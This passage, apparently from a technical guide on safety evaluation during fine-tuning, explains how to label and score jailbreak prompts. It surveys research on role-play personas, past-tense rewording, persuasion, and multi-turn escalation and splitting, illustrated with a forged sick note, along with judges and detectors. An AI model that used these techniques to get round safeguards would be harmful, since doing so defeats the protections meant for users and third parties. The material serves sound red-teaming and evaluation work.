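Some prompts fit more than one category, so the categories need to be checked in a fixed order. A prompt is role-play if the user asks the model to speak as someone else, even if the user also states the harmful aim openly. Otherwise, it is direct if the user states the harmful aim as their own. It is indirect if it meets neither condition but a full answer would still give the forger what they need.

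A request that comes with an argument for compliance is still direct if it states the harmful purpose, and indirect if it leaves that purpose out. A user who asks for a forged note and adds that a lawyer approves has made a direct request, while one who poses as a fraud investigator and never mentions handing the note in has made an indirect one. Translation and encoding are a separate property, because a direct request in Morse code is still direct.

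Role-play is easy to confuse with fiction writing, but in role-play the model answers as a character, whom the user can go on questioning. A request for a story that contains a working forgery belongs with the indirect prompts, because the model remains the author and describes what the characters do.

A developer can also give the model a persona through the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that precede the user's first message. A shop that gives its assistant a cheerful name and manner this way is not attacking the model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, study cases where the developer's role conflicts with the attacker's. The developer assigns the model the role of a safe assistant, while some of the attacks assign it a character that ignores safety rules. They tested six kinds of jailbreak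 (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals) on several model families, including Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama.

Adding a few example exchanges to the safe role raised the rate of safe answers by 2.0% on average, but adding examples to a system prompt that instead set safe answering as the task lowered it by 6.6%. The developer's wording can evidently change the scores, so the stream should run under the system prompt the finished product will use.

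### When a rewording asks for something else

An indirect prompt belongs with the harmful items only if it keeps the harmful intent. One check is to imagine an answer that fully satisfies the reworded prompt, and to ask whether it would satisfy the direct request too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, build this into their definition of a successful attack:

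J(M(P), R) = yes

Here R is the original harmful request, P is the reworded prompt, M(P) is the model's answer to P, and J is the judge. The judge compares the answer with R, not P, so if R asks how to commit forgery, a harmless history of forgery should not count as a success.

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar criterion, counting an attack as successful only if the answer is clear, complete and on topic for the original question. The scoring prompt of *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints, also includes the original forbidden request. The judge records whether the model refused and rates how convincing and specific the answer was.

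This settles the scoring but not the expected response, because the reworded prompt may be a legitimate question. If every full answer would help the forger, the prompt keeps the direct request's label. If a good answer can leave out the method, the prompt stays in the stream, but the developer should accept a careful partial answer as well as a refusal. This matters for models with safe-completion training, such as GPT-5 Thinking. If no sensible answer would help a forger, the rewording has created a different, permissible request that belongs with the harmless prompts.

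Automatic rewording produces many prompts that stray from the original request. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a system that turns plain harmful requests into jailbreaks, then uses two classifiers to discard rewordings that have drifted off topic or no longer carry much risk. On Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, the two filters together cut the average number of tries per successful attack from 3.64 to 2.46. Many of the unfiltered rewordings were probably harmless questions, which could be miscounted as attacks that the model resisted.

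Wrong labels do more damage in a validation stream than in an ordinary benchmark, because a training controller acts on them. Suppose eight of a stream's 40 indirect prompts are permissible questions mislabeled as harmful. A model that answers those eight and refuses the other 32 behaves correctly, yet its recorded attack success rate (ASR) is 20%. The controller would add more refusal training, and the score would improve only as the model learned to refuse permissible questions. Once the developer relabels the eight as harmless, ASR is 0 out of 32, and refusing any of the eight counts as over-refusal.

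Throwing out every doubtful prompt would also be a mistake, because only indirect requests with an obvious aim would remain, and these measure little beyond what direct requests already measure.

A role can also spoil an item by causing a refusal that has nothing to do with safety. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT answered a plain request for a series of campaign emails, but declined it under one jailbreak persona because writing emails was not the character's purpose. A count of refusals would record that as a safe answer.

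### Three hard cases

The historical question is probably the easiest disguise to write and among the hardest to label. A good answer to a question about forged sick notes in the 1970s explains why people forged them and what employers did about it, but the question may also draw out a method. Describing the method does no harm if it relied on paperwork that no longer exists, but if it still works, the answer should count as harmful, whatever date the question gives.

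Andriushchenko and Flammarion encountered this problem with OpenAI's early reasoning models. With GPT-4 as the judge, past-tense attacks succeeded on 84% of requests for o1-mini and 78% for o1-preview. But the answers were often "dual-use" and less helpful to an attacker, for example because they gave general information when the request was for a finished text. With a second judge, whose instructions required specific harmful detail, the success rate was 50% for both models.

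When a request asks for technical detail for a novel, the developer can use a different check and imagine cutting the technical passage out of the story. If a forger could use the passage as it stands, the fictional frame has made no difference. A scene in which a character forges a sick note needs the character's nervousness, a plausible setting and the risk of discovery, but seldom a document that would fool a real employer. Sick notes are so short that a story may print one in full, which would give the reader a usable forgery. The expected response is to write the scene and leave the note incomplete.

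The third case is a question whose intent nobody can determine, such as what a genuine sick note contains and how employers check one. A personnel manager and a forger could send the same message, so the label has to depend on the consequences of answering. General information about sick notes is useful to many honest people and gives a forger little help, so this item should count as harmless. For a far more dangerous subject, the same ambiguity could justify a cautious partial answer. If annotators who know the policy still disagree about an item, the developer should leave it out of the ASR, because an arbitrary label gives the controller no useful information.

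Models differ widely on such requests. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested 56 models on 44 kinds of potentially unsafe request. Most of the models readily gave legal advice, but Gemini-1.5-Flash refused all ten requests for it. Either behaviour counts as a failure only if it goes against the developer's policy.

### One intent in several styles

If the direct prompts in a stream are about weapons and the role-play prompts are about fraud, a difference between their scores could come from the style or from the subject. The remedy is a *paired-intent* design, in which the developer writes each intent in several styles. Then the subject is the same on both sides of the comparison, and the effect of role-play is

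effect = (b − c) / n

where n is the number of intents, b is the number that the model answers harmfully only in the role-play version, and c is the number that it answers harmfully only in the direct version.

If attacks succeed for 5 of 100 intents in both versions, for 15 only in role-play and for 3 only as direct requests, the ASR is 8% for direct requests and 20% for role-play, an effect of 12 points. Two unrelated sets of prompts could give the same pair of rates just because one covered topics that models refuse less often.

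Pairing also lets the controller choose which refusals to replay. If the model starts to help with forged notes in every style of request, it has lost refusals on that subject, and the replay buffer should supply more refusals about forgery. If it helps only in the crooked-clerk role-play, the buffer should supply more role-play refusals, on forgery and on other subjects.

Most experiments on attack style present the same requests in several forms. Andriushchenko and Flammarion wrote each of 100 requests in the present, past and future tense. Huang and colleagues applied 11 attack methods to each of 60 questions, giving 660 prompts. SORRY-Bench has 440 direct requests and 20 rewordings of each.

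Pairing, however, leaves room for fewer intents. A stream of 200 prompts can hold 200 intents in one style or 50 intents in four, and rewordings of one intent will often fail together, so they carry less information than separate intents. A reasonable compromise is to use about 66 intents, each written as a direct request, an indirect request and a role-play. The developer can rotate the five indirect routes so that each appears about 13 times. That is too few to score each route separately, but it keeps the indirect stratum from depending on a single route, such as the past tense.

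Some intents do not fit every style. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that the past tense worked well for general knowledge but was sometimes less effective for very specific requests, such as a poem glorifying a particular event. In the sick note example, a user can ask in the past tense how people forged notes, but cannot easily request the note itself that way. For intents that call for a finished text, an academic purpose or a third party is a better choice.

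### Role-play in early jailbreaks

Most early jailbreak attacks used role-play. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, collected 78 prompts from a website that specialised in jailbreaks. They classified 97.4% as "pretending", meaning that the prompt changes the setting of the conversation but keeps its intention. Besides role-play, that category includes pretended research experiments, which are indirect requests. The paper's counts of attempts imply that 70 of the 78 prompts, or 90%, gave the model a character to play.

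The jailbreak prompts were very effective at the time. When asked plainly about fraud and deception, GPT-4 gave a forbidden answer in none of 25 attempts, but it did so in 76.5% of 1,950 attempts when the same questions were placed inside the jailbreak prompts. For political campaigning, it answered all 25 plain questions. Items that a model already answers when asked plainly cannot be used to measure whether an attack style works.

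Shen and colleagues gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts averaged 555 tokens. In the earliest and most widespread family, users told ChatGPT to play a character that had no rules. Later families added devices such as a fake developer mode or a false claim about what the model could not know.

OpenAI learned to block many of these prompts. On the version of ChatGPT released in November 2023, about 71% of them had an ASR below 10%. But the protection depended partly on their exact wording. When Shen and colleagues changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, ASR rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. A model could therefore look safe on a role-play stratum built from one famous template while slightly different role-plays still worked. The developer should vary the characters, settings and wording.

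These collections cannot show how much role-play contributes by itself. People shared these prompts because the prompts worked, and most of them combined several tactics. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports an average of 6.3 tactics per prompt in 16,854 adversarial prompts from real chat logs.

### Changing one thing at a time

Xie and colleagues avoided that problem by changing one feature of each prompt at a time. They wrote all 440 requests as plain commands, reworded each in 20 ways, and tested eight models on the prompts. The table shows the percentage of direct requests that five of these models fulfilled, and the change in percentage points for four of the rewordings. In the persuasion technique "misrepresentation", the user lies about who they are or what they want.

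| Model | Direct command | As a question | Role-play | Technical terms | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | +2 | +5 | +19 | +65 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22 | +2 | −4 | +10 | +29 |
| Llama-3-70B | 35 | −1 | +8 | +10 | +45 |
| Gemma-7B | 18 | −1 | 0 | +17 | +66 |
| Mistral-7B | 67 | −13 | +30 | +16 | +22 |

Role-play alone had little effect on the models that refused most direct requests, but a large effect on Mistral-7B, which refused few. False purposes and other kinds of persuasion worked far better on most models. With misrepresentation, GPT-4o fulfilled about 95% of the requests. Some of that 65-point effect may come from rewordings that ask for something milder than the original, but the effect would still be large after a sizeable correction.

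The results are easier to reconcile with the 2023 attacks if role-play is not treated as a single technique. The early prompts may have worked because they were long combinations of tricks, selected for success, in which playing a character was only one part. A validation stream needs both simple role-plays, which test whether speaking as someone else weakens refusal, and combined prompts, which are closer to what determined users send. The two types should have separate scores, because when a model fails on a combined prompt, we can't tell which trick caused the failure.

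Encoded requests show how a low ASR can mislead. When requests were written in Morse code and similar ciphers, fulfilment mostly fell to nearly zero because the models could not follow the prompt and produced nonsense, which the judge counted as refusal. GPT-4o could decode two of the four ciphers, and its fulfilment rates on those were 12 and 16 percentage points higher than in plain English.

### The past-tense experiment

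The best-known evidence on indirect requests comes from Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 2024 study. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each as a question about the past. They made 20 attempts per request, each with a new rewording and a new answer, and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked.

Rewording requests in the past tense, with twenty attempts per request, raised the attack success rate (ASR) on GPT-4o from 1% for direct requests to 88%. ASR rose from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% on Llama-3 8B. Because twenty attempts give an attacker more chances, the fairer comparison is with a single past-tense attempt, which still succeeded on 57% of requests for GPT-4o.

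If every request had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, more than 98% would succeed within five attempts. The actual success rate levelled off at 88%, so the past tense must work on some requests almost immediately and on others hardly at all. For most models, nearly all requests involving hacking, fraud and economic harm succeeded, while the rate was lower for harassment and disinformation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that harassment and disinformation requests contain more telltale words.

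The future tense was less effective, with a success rate of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 53% for the past tense on Claude. A developer who tested Claude with future-tense prompts alone would have concluded that it was almost immune to indirect requests. The measured rate also depends on the judge. For past-tense requests to GPT-4o, it was 88% with GPT-4 as the judge and 65% with the stricter judge.

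All these models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The study is still useful as an example of a gap that direct prompts could not reveal. Models that refused 99 or 100 of the direct requests differed by as much as 61 points once the tense changed.

### Results on a 2026 model

*PsychoSafe* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. The project is about refusals that offer psychological support, and the team used SORRY-Bench to check how often the model still complied with harmful requests. They ran 403 of the direct requests and 19 rewordings of each under three system prompts. The table gives the percentage of requests the model complied with.

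| System prompt | Direct requests | Average of 19 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 25.4 |
| One line: the model is a helpful assistant | 13.2 | 25.4 |
| Long instructions for supportive refusals | 13.6 | 19.0 |

The one-line prompt reduced compliance with direct requests by 3.9 points and made no difference to the rewordings. The long prompt did slightly worse than the short one on direct requests but much better on the rewordings. Measuring only direct requests would have made the two prompts look about equally effective, although the long one gave considerably more protection.

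The average covers writing styles, persuasion, encodings and translations, so it does not isolate role-play or indirect requests. Persuasion was again the most effective of these groups. The figures also come from one model family, and the system prompts changed the model's behaviour without any training, so fine-tuning could change its responses to these styles in other ways.

Barmina and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on about 7,000 harmful prompts with supportive refusals. Its compliance on SORRY-Bench dropped to 0.0%, both for the direct requests and on average for the rewordings. They also tested both models on XSTest, whose 200 unsafe prompts closely resemble safe ones. The original model refused 59.0% of those, and the fine-tuned model only 17.0%.

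A controller whose stream came from SORRY-Bench would have recorded a perfect score in every style while refusals elsewhere collapsed. Part of the gap may come from scoring, because the SORRY-Bench judge checks for harmful help while the XSTest judge checks for a refusal, and an answer can contain neither. Barmina and colleagues attribute the gap to narrow training data, which covered five areas such as self-harm and weapons. In either case, writing a set of intents in 20 styles does not cover intents missing from the set.

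### What the public prompt sets contain

Developers seldom write a safety stream from nothing, and four public sets are obvious places to start.

| Set | Harmful prompts | Styles |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Standard, contextual, copyright and multimodal requests | Standard requests are direct; separate attack methods supply other styles |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | Direct only |
| SORRY-Bench | 440, plus 8,800 rewordings | Direct, then one change at a time, including role-play and persuasion |
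| WildJailbreak | 50,050 direct and 82,728 adversarial for training; 2,000 adversarial for evaluation | Direct, and mixtures of two to seven tactics |

*HarmBench* (2024) is a framework for comparing attacks, and its first evaluation ran 18 attack methods on 33 models. It keeps requests separate from attacks, so using its standard requests unmodified tests only direct requests. *WildTeaming at Scale* uses 159 of them unmodified as starting points for jailbreaks. HarmBench's contextual requests are closer to indirect requests because, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026), they set the harmful intent in a realistic story or personal situation.

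If the HarmBench prompts behind SafeAnchor's repair step are standard requests with no attack method around them, that controller measures only direct refusals.

StrongREJECT has the most carefully screened direct requests. It includes only prompts that the latest models from the major providers refused and that a person with internet access could answer within an hour. A well-trained model should therefore comply with almost none of them at the start of fine-tuning, and any rise in compliance is a warning. The screening also excludes the borderline requests on which models disagree.

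SORRY-Bench is the best source of paired intents. It covers its 44 topics evenly, with ten requests for each, whereas the ten earlier sets that Xie and colleagues examined had about three times as many prompts on fraud as on self-harm. Its 20 rewordings include role-play and persuasion techniques, but the persuasion techniques only partly cover indirect requests, and none of the rewordings changes the tense. A developer would have to add past-tense, hypothetical and partial requests.

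WildJailbreak, the dataset that accompanies *WildTeaming at Scale*, is by far the largest and has the most varied attacks. Its adversarial prompts are made from its direct ones, so each pair shares the same intent. But each adversarial prompt combines several tactics, so these prompts fit better in a stratum for combined tactics than in one for role-play or indirect requests. The dataset also has harmless counterparts for both kinds of prompt, including role-plays that look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful.

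Public prompts may already be in the model's training data. Barmina and colleagues found 37 of SORRY-Bench's 440 requests in their own fine-tuning set, because both drew on the same public collections. They removed those requests and all their rewordings before testing. A developer who borrows public prompts should check them against both the new training data and the replay buffer, comparing intent as well as wording. A search for identical text would miss a training example that makes the same request in the past tense.

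## Multi-turn attacks

The attacks covered so far fit into a single message. ProxyMix's safety validation stream also includes multi-turn jailbreaks. A *multi-turn attack* is one whose harm depends on the conversation so far. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a comparison of such attacks under equal conditions, write the model's reply at turn t as

rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

where qₜ is the user's latest message and Hₜ₋₁ is everything both sides wrote before it. To check whether an item belongs in this stratum, the developer can delete Hₜ₋₁ and send the last message alone. If the message no longer asks for anything harmful, or if the model now refuses a request that it had granted, the conversation was doing some of the work. If nothing changes, the item is an ordinary direct, indirect or role-play prompt with some chat in front of it.

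### Escalation, splitting and repetition

In *gradual escalation*, the user starts with innocent questions and moves a little closer to the harmful request with each message, often by building on the model's own answers. Someone who wants a forged sick note might ask why employers require sick notes, ask what a genuine one contains, request an invented sample for a training course, and finally ask the model to adapt that sample to a real clinic. The best-known automated version is Crescendo.

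In *splitting*, the user asks for parts that each look harmless and combines them afterwards. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) tested this by breaking harmful requests into smaller questions and spreading them over several turns. GPT-4 rated the answers as much less harmful when the same questions were sent in one message.

*Plain repetition* means sending the same request again after a refusal. A model's answers are partly random, so a request that it refuses nine times may succeed the tenth time. If the user opens a new conversation for each attempt, this isn't a multi-turn attack, but it matters here because many automated multi-turn attacks resend or reword refused messages. Their success rates therefore combine the effect of the conversation with the effect of trying again.

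### Why safe turns can make an unsafe conversation

In the splitting version of the sick note attack, the model supplies a page layout, some medical wording and a signature block. A judge that reads each reply separately will probably pass all three. The judge needs to read the replies together and compare them with the original intent:

J(r₁, r₂, …, r_T ; R) = yes

This is the criterion that Andriushchenko and Flammarion used for single reworded prompts, extended to a conversation of T turns.

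*MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests models on conversations that include images, found that models often answer the early harmless questions correctly but fail to change their behaviour as the conversation escalates. Developers have begun to report on this kind of case separately. OpenAI, for instance, says GPT-6 Astra handles severe cases more safely than its predecessor when the risk comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request.

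Small failure rates also add up. If a model has a 2% chance of giving an unsafe reply at each turn, and the turns are independent, it gets through eight turns safely 0.98⁸ ≈ 85% of the time. A 2% failure rate per reply is then a 15% failure rate per conversation. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which presents a training method for models that handle images and text, therefore scores whole conversations in several ways. They include the share with any unsafe reply, the share that fail on the final turn, and the share that are still safe after turn t. The standard estimate of that last quantity is

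S(t) = Π (1 − dⱼ / nⱼ), multiplied over turns j = 1 to t

where nⱼ is the number of conversations that reach turn j without an unsafe reply and dⱼ is the number that fail there. It allows for conversations of different lengths. The choice of score matters because a model that gives in at turn three and recovers by turn five passes a test of the final turn only.

### Fixed transcripts and live users

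Multi-turn attacks are harder to store than single-message prompts, which can be saved in a file and sent to every checkpoint. Half of a conversation comes from the model, and the model changes during fine-tuning.

The simplest solution is a *fixed transcript*, which stores both sides of the conversation. The model replies to each user message and the judge scores that reply, but the stored reply goes into the history. Every checkpoint gets identical input, so the scores are easy to compare. A variant that uses less compute keeps the stored history and scores only the *last reply*.

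The drawback is that the stored replies may be ones that the model would never write. The chance of a harmful ending is

P(harm) = Σₕ P(h) · P(harmful reply | h)

summed over all the histories h that could arise. A fixed transcript measures the second factor for one history and gives no information about P(h), which fine-tuning also changes. Suppose the stored assistant turns come from the original model, which politely declined to write the sample sick note. If the fine-tuned model would now write it, the transcript hides the change by putting the old refusal in the history. The error can also go the other way, when the transcript contains a cooperative answer that the model in training would have refused to give.

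A *live simulated user* avoids this because another model plays the user, reads each reply and decides what to write next. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 includes mental health tests with simulated adversarial users. Some of Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that adapting to the replies makes an attack stronger. They tested five attacks with a limit of ten exchanges per request, and counted a success only if three judges agreed. On GPT-4o, the two attacks that write their messages during the conversation succeeded on 67.3% and 59.8% of requests. The three that plan their messages in advance succeeded on 44.7%, 19.5% and 17.6%. The attacks also differ in other ways, so adapting to the replies may not explain the whole gap.

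Live users add noise, since two checks of the same checkpoint can produce different conversations, and their runs can also crash. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, ran Crescendo on 200 requests, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the attacker and an 8-billion-parameter model as the target. They report an attack success rate (ASR) of 74.5%, or 149 successes. The other 51 runs crashed because the attacker's input had grown too long. Every run that finished succeeded, so the ASR was below 100% because of crashes, not refusals.

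One compromise is a *scripted user*, whose messages are fixed while the model writes its own replies. The next message may not fit those replies, as when the script thanks the model for information the model declined to give. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in a large set of multi-turn attacks. GPT-4.1-mini rated how naturally these conversations flowed, on a scale from 0 to 1. They scored 0.95 when the target was GPT-4.1-mini, which seldom refuses outright, and 0.71 when it was Llama-3.1-8B, which tends to end the discussion with a short refusal.

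| Design | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed transcript, every reply scored | The turn at which the model gives in, for that history | Changes in what the model would have written earlier |
| Stored history, last reply scored | Whether the model gives in at the end | The same changes, unsafe earlier replies and most split requests |
| Scripted user | Harm that builds up across the model's own replies | Attackers who adapt to a refusal |
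| Live simulated user | Escalation that follows the model's replies | Small changes between checks, because of noise |

ProxyMix also needs known conversation histories, because its frozen policy receives losses on reference answers, which a developer can't write in advance for a history that doesn't exist yet. From a live conversation, a developer can measure a refusal rate but not this type of loss.

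### The cost of a check every 50 steps

Suppose the stream has 40 conversations with five user messages each, and a run of 1,000 steps includes 20 checks. A "call" here is one reply from the model being trained, one message from the simulated user or one judgement.

| Design | Model replies | Simulated user messages | Judgements | Calls per check | Calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored history, last reply | 40 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 1,600 |
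| Scripted user, judged once at the end | 200 | 0 | 40 | 240 | 4,800 |
| Fixed transcript, every reply | 200 | 0 | 200 | 400 | 8,000 |
| Live user, judged at every turn | 200 | 200 | 200 | 600 | 12,000 |

The live user takes 7.5 times as much compute as the last-reply design, and more if the simulator is a larger model. Retries add much more. The maximum is 24,000 calls per run with the ten exchanges per conversation that Zhang and colleagues allowed in their limited setting, and 120,000 with the 50 exchanges in their generous setting.

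Delay may be a bigger problem than the number of calls. With stored histories, the model can write all its replies in parallel, and the judge can then score them in parallel. A live conversation has to go from simulator to model to judge five times, so training has to wait for 15 steps that run one after another.

A mixed schedule seems best for escalation. The developer scores the model's final reply to a stored history every 50 steps and runs live conversations every 500 steps, for a total of 2,800 calls. The developer then replaces some old stored histories with live conversations, which keeps the stored replies close to what the model now writes. New histories may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the developer should score the same checkpoint on both sets before switching. Otherwise the training controller could react to a change in the test rather than a change in the model.

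Split requests are better suited to a scripted user, because the questions hardly depend on the answers. Plain repetition doesn't need a conversation, since the developer can sample several answers to each direct request.

### The construction of MultiBreak

A developer can take scripts from several public sets. Song and colleagues compare theirs with four others, and count distinct intents after removing near-duplicates.

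| Set | Conversations | Distinct intents | User turns | Source of the conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSafe | 1,400 | 961 | 3 | Written by a language model |
| MHJ | 537 | 406 | 2–34 | Written by human testers against a live model |
| SafeDialBench | 2,037 | 1,078 | 3–10 | Written by a language model, against a live model |
| RedQueen | 56,000 | 656 | 1 or 3–5 | 1,400 requests placed in 40 templates |
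| MultiBreak | 10,389 | 2,665 | 2–6 | Written by fine-tuned models |

RedQueen has the most conversations but the second-fewest intents, which is why the number of conversations says little about coverage.

To build MultiBreak, Song and colleagues pooled existing single-turn and multi-turn sets, then removed near-duplicates and prompts that seemed harmless. This left 3,010 intents and 2,201 conversations. They fine-tuned three open models on this data and had them write attack scripts of two to six turns for the intents. Four other open models answered the scripts, and two judges, Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers.

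A script entered the set if it succeeded in at least 75% of the combinations of model and judge and stayed close enough in meaning to the original intent. Another model rewrote scripts with mixed results, and those that then reached 75% also entered. Song and colleagues discarded the rest, retrained the script writers on the enlarged set, and repeated the process with the intents that still had no successful script.

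The resulting set has the most even spread of the five over 26 harm categories, but much less variety in method. The paper classifies about 91% of the scripts as using escalation or a role and scene, so a developer who needs split requests has to write more of them.

### Results by model and judge

The table gives the ASR, in percent, for one attempt per script. "Best other" is the highest ASR among the other four sets.

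| Model | MultiBreak, Llama Guard | Best other, Llama Guard | MultiBreak, GPT-4o-mini | Best other, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.3 | 29.3 | 26.6 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.1 | 43.7 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 48.8 | 63.0 | 51.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 67.7 | 40.1 | 69.6 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.8 | 40.2 | 80.4 | 70.1 |

MultiBreak comes first in every row, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the judge. On the DeepSeek model, the lead is 54 points with Llama Guard and 3 with GPT-4o-mini. For that model, Llama Guard flagged 60% of the answers that human raters considered harmless, while GPT-4o-mini missed most of those they considered harmful.

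Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini had also selected the scripts, so the set may favour scripts that produce answers these two judges tend to wrongly classify as harmful. With two newer judges, Song and colleagues measured ASRs of 73.5% and 43.9% for the DeepSeek model. The gap between judges could be even wider on a stronger model such as GPT-5, where RedQueen's ASR was 0.9% with Llama Guard as the judge and 51.1% with GPT-4o-mini.

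The set keeps only scripts that worked, so these rates don't estimate the risk in ordinary use, or even from a typical attacker. This selection also changed the mix of topics. Risky medical, legal, financial and technical advice grew from 8% of the original intents to 25% of the final set, while fraud fell from 20% to 9%.

In a small extra experiment, Song and colleagues had their models write scripts for 50 new intents, and they mention no filter for success at this stage. On three open models, the plain requests succeeded 8% to 14% of the time, scripts of two to six turns 15% to 21%, and scripts of seven to ten turns 15% to 18%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the shorter scripts succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 63% or 68% for the selected set. The intents differ, so the comparison is rough, but selection probably accounts for much of the gap.

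High success rates also make the set awkward for a validation stream. If 68% of the scripts already work on the starting model, only the other 32% can show that it is getting worse. The developer could keep only the scripts that the starting model resists, but many of those would work on a later attempt. With five attempts per script, ASR on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 68.2% to 91.3%, so nearly three quarters of the scripts that failed the first time worked within four more attempts. If the developer selected scripts because they failed once, the model would seem worse at the next check even if training had changed nothing. The developer should select scripts over several attempts, then run the starting model on them again to get a fair baseline.

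### Is it the conversation or the number of tries?

Song and colleagues also compared multi-turn scripts with single-turn attacks on the same intents. The multi-turn scripts had a higher ASR, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In harm categories where single-turn attacks did worst, six-turn scripts raised ASR by up to 44.8 points. However, the single-turn attacks came from a different tool, and Song and colleagues don't say that these attacks had to pass the same filter for success. In the test with 50 new intents, the advantage of two to six turns was only 3 to 13 points, and more than six turns brought no consistent gain.

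A more general objection is that a multi-turn attacker often gets several tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If a single request succeeds with probability p = 10%, the chance that at least one of K = 5 independent attempts succeeds is 41%. A multi-turn attack that gets five replies from the model and succeeds 40% of the time may therefore be no better than making the request five times.

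*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about jailbreaks in general. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests from an earlier benchmark to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier benchmark had reached 88%, also with about 50 tries, and most were below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the 83% is somewhat inflated because some of the requests were not really harmful.

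*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports a similar experiment at an ordinary level of randomness. A strict judge found no successes on 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B with one answer per request, but at least one success for half of the requests with 100 answers each. A rough manual check put that share at 42%.

Both experiments repeated single requests in new conversations, so they show how effective repetition can be but not how much of the multi-turn advantage it explains. Zhang and colleagues come closer to measuring this. When they cut the budget from 50 exchanges to 10, ASR on GPT-5 fell from 81.1% to 45.9% for one attack and from 56.6% to 31.8% for another, so much of the success of these two attacks came from extra tries. Crescendo's ASR stayed at about 24%, so its success doesn't seem to depend on a large budget, though ten exchanges still allow some retries.

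*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet* reports that the human multi-turn attacks in MHJ succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences whose ASR was below 10% for automated single-turn attacks. The same objection applies to this comparison, because it changes both the attacker and the number of turns, and human testers can learn from each refusal.

Other evidence suggests that the conversation matters for some attacks and some models. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) tested the same attacks as a single message and over several turns, and found average success rates of 21.0% and 24.1%. The difference was larger on some models. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only over several turns and 8.3% only in one message, while on GPT-3.5 no attack needed several turns. The Claude percentages could come from as few as twelve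 successful attacks, and random variation between answers would make some attacks succeed in only one format anyway.

*APort Vault* (2026) tests whether AI agents make payments they should not. Multi-turn attacks succeeded more often than single-turn attacks, and nearly all of the difference came from attacks with forged receipts. These succeeded in 112 of 2,183 multi-turn attempts and 1 of 2,184 single-turn attempts. All other attacks together succeeded in 18 of 34,253 multi-turn attempts and 9 of 36,020 single-turn attempts. An average over all multi-turn attacks can therefore depend mostly on one technique, which is a good reason to score escalation and splitting separately.

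To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would take the same intents, allow the same number of model replies, use the same judge and compare four conditions:

- the plain request, sent in a new conversation each time
- the plain request after harmless chat of the same length as the attack
- the text of the whole attack in one message
- the attack as a conversation

If the plain request succeeds as often as the full attack, several tries are enough to explain the result. If the attack beats the plain request but not its own one-message version, the content helps but splitting it into turns does not. The condition with harmless chat shows whether length alone weakens refusals. *TurnWise* (2026) makes a similar comparison to measure ability, comparing a model's reply in a conversation with its reply to an equivalent single prompt. None of the safety studies above ran all four conditions.

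The experimenter has to run the repeated plain requests rather than calculate their success rate from the formula, because some requests succeed almost at once and others hardly ever, as in the past-tense experiment. A few tries per request may be enough. In tests on small models, *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (Luo and Gowda, 2026) found that about three answers per request revealed most of the observable failures.

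The distinction also affects what a controller should do. If failures come from repeated tries, the model's ordinary refusals are unreliable, and the natural remedy is to replay more examples of ordinary refusals. If failures appear only after a particular kind of history, the replay buffer should include conversations that end in a refusal.

### Single-prompt safety signals inside conversations

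Because conversations are expensive to test, a developer might prefer to check the model's internal signals for signs of an attack, using a detector built on single prompts. Sheta and colleagues tested one such detector, GradSafe. It pairs a prompt with the beginning of a compliant answer, computes the resulting gradient, and measures how closely its direction matches one typical of unsafe prompts.

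Performance here is ROC-AUC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless conversation, so 0.5 is chance. On the 537 MHJ conversations, GradSafe reached 0.98 when the harmless examples were 183 tidy conversations written by a language model. With 2,000 real user conversations instead, it dropped to 0.76, and a threshold chosen on the artificial conversations flagged more than 90% of the real ones. For the 149 successful Crescendo attacks, scoring each user message separately gave 0.50, and scoring longer stretches of the conversation ranked the attacks below ordinary chat.

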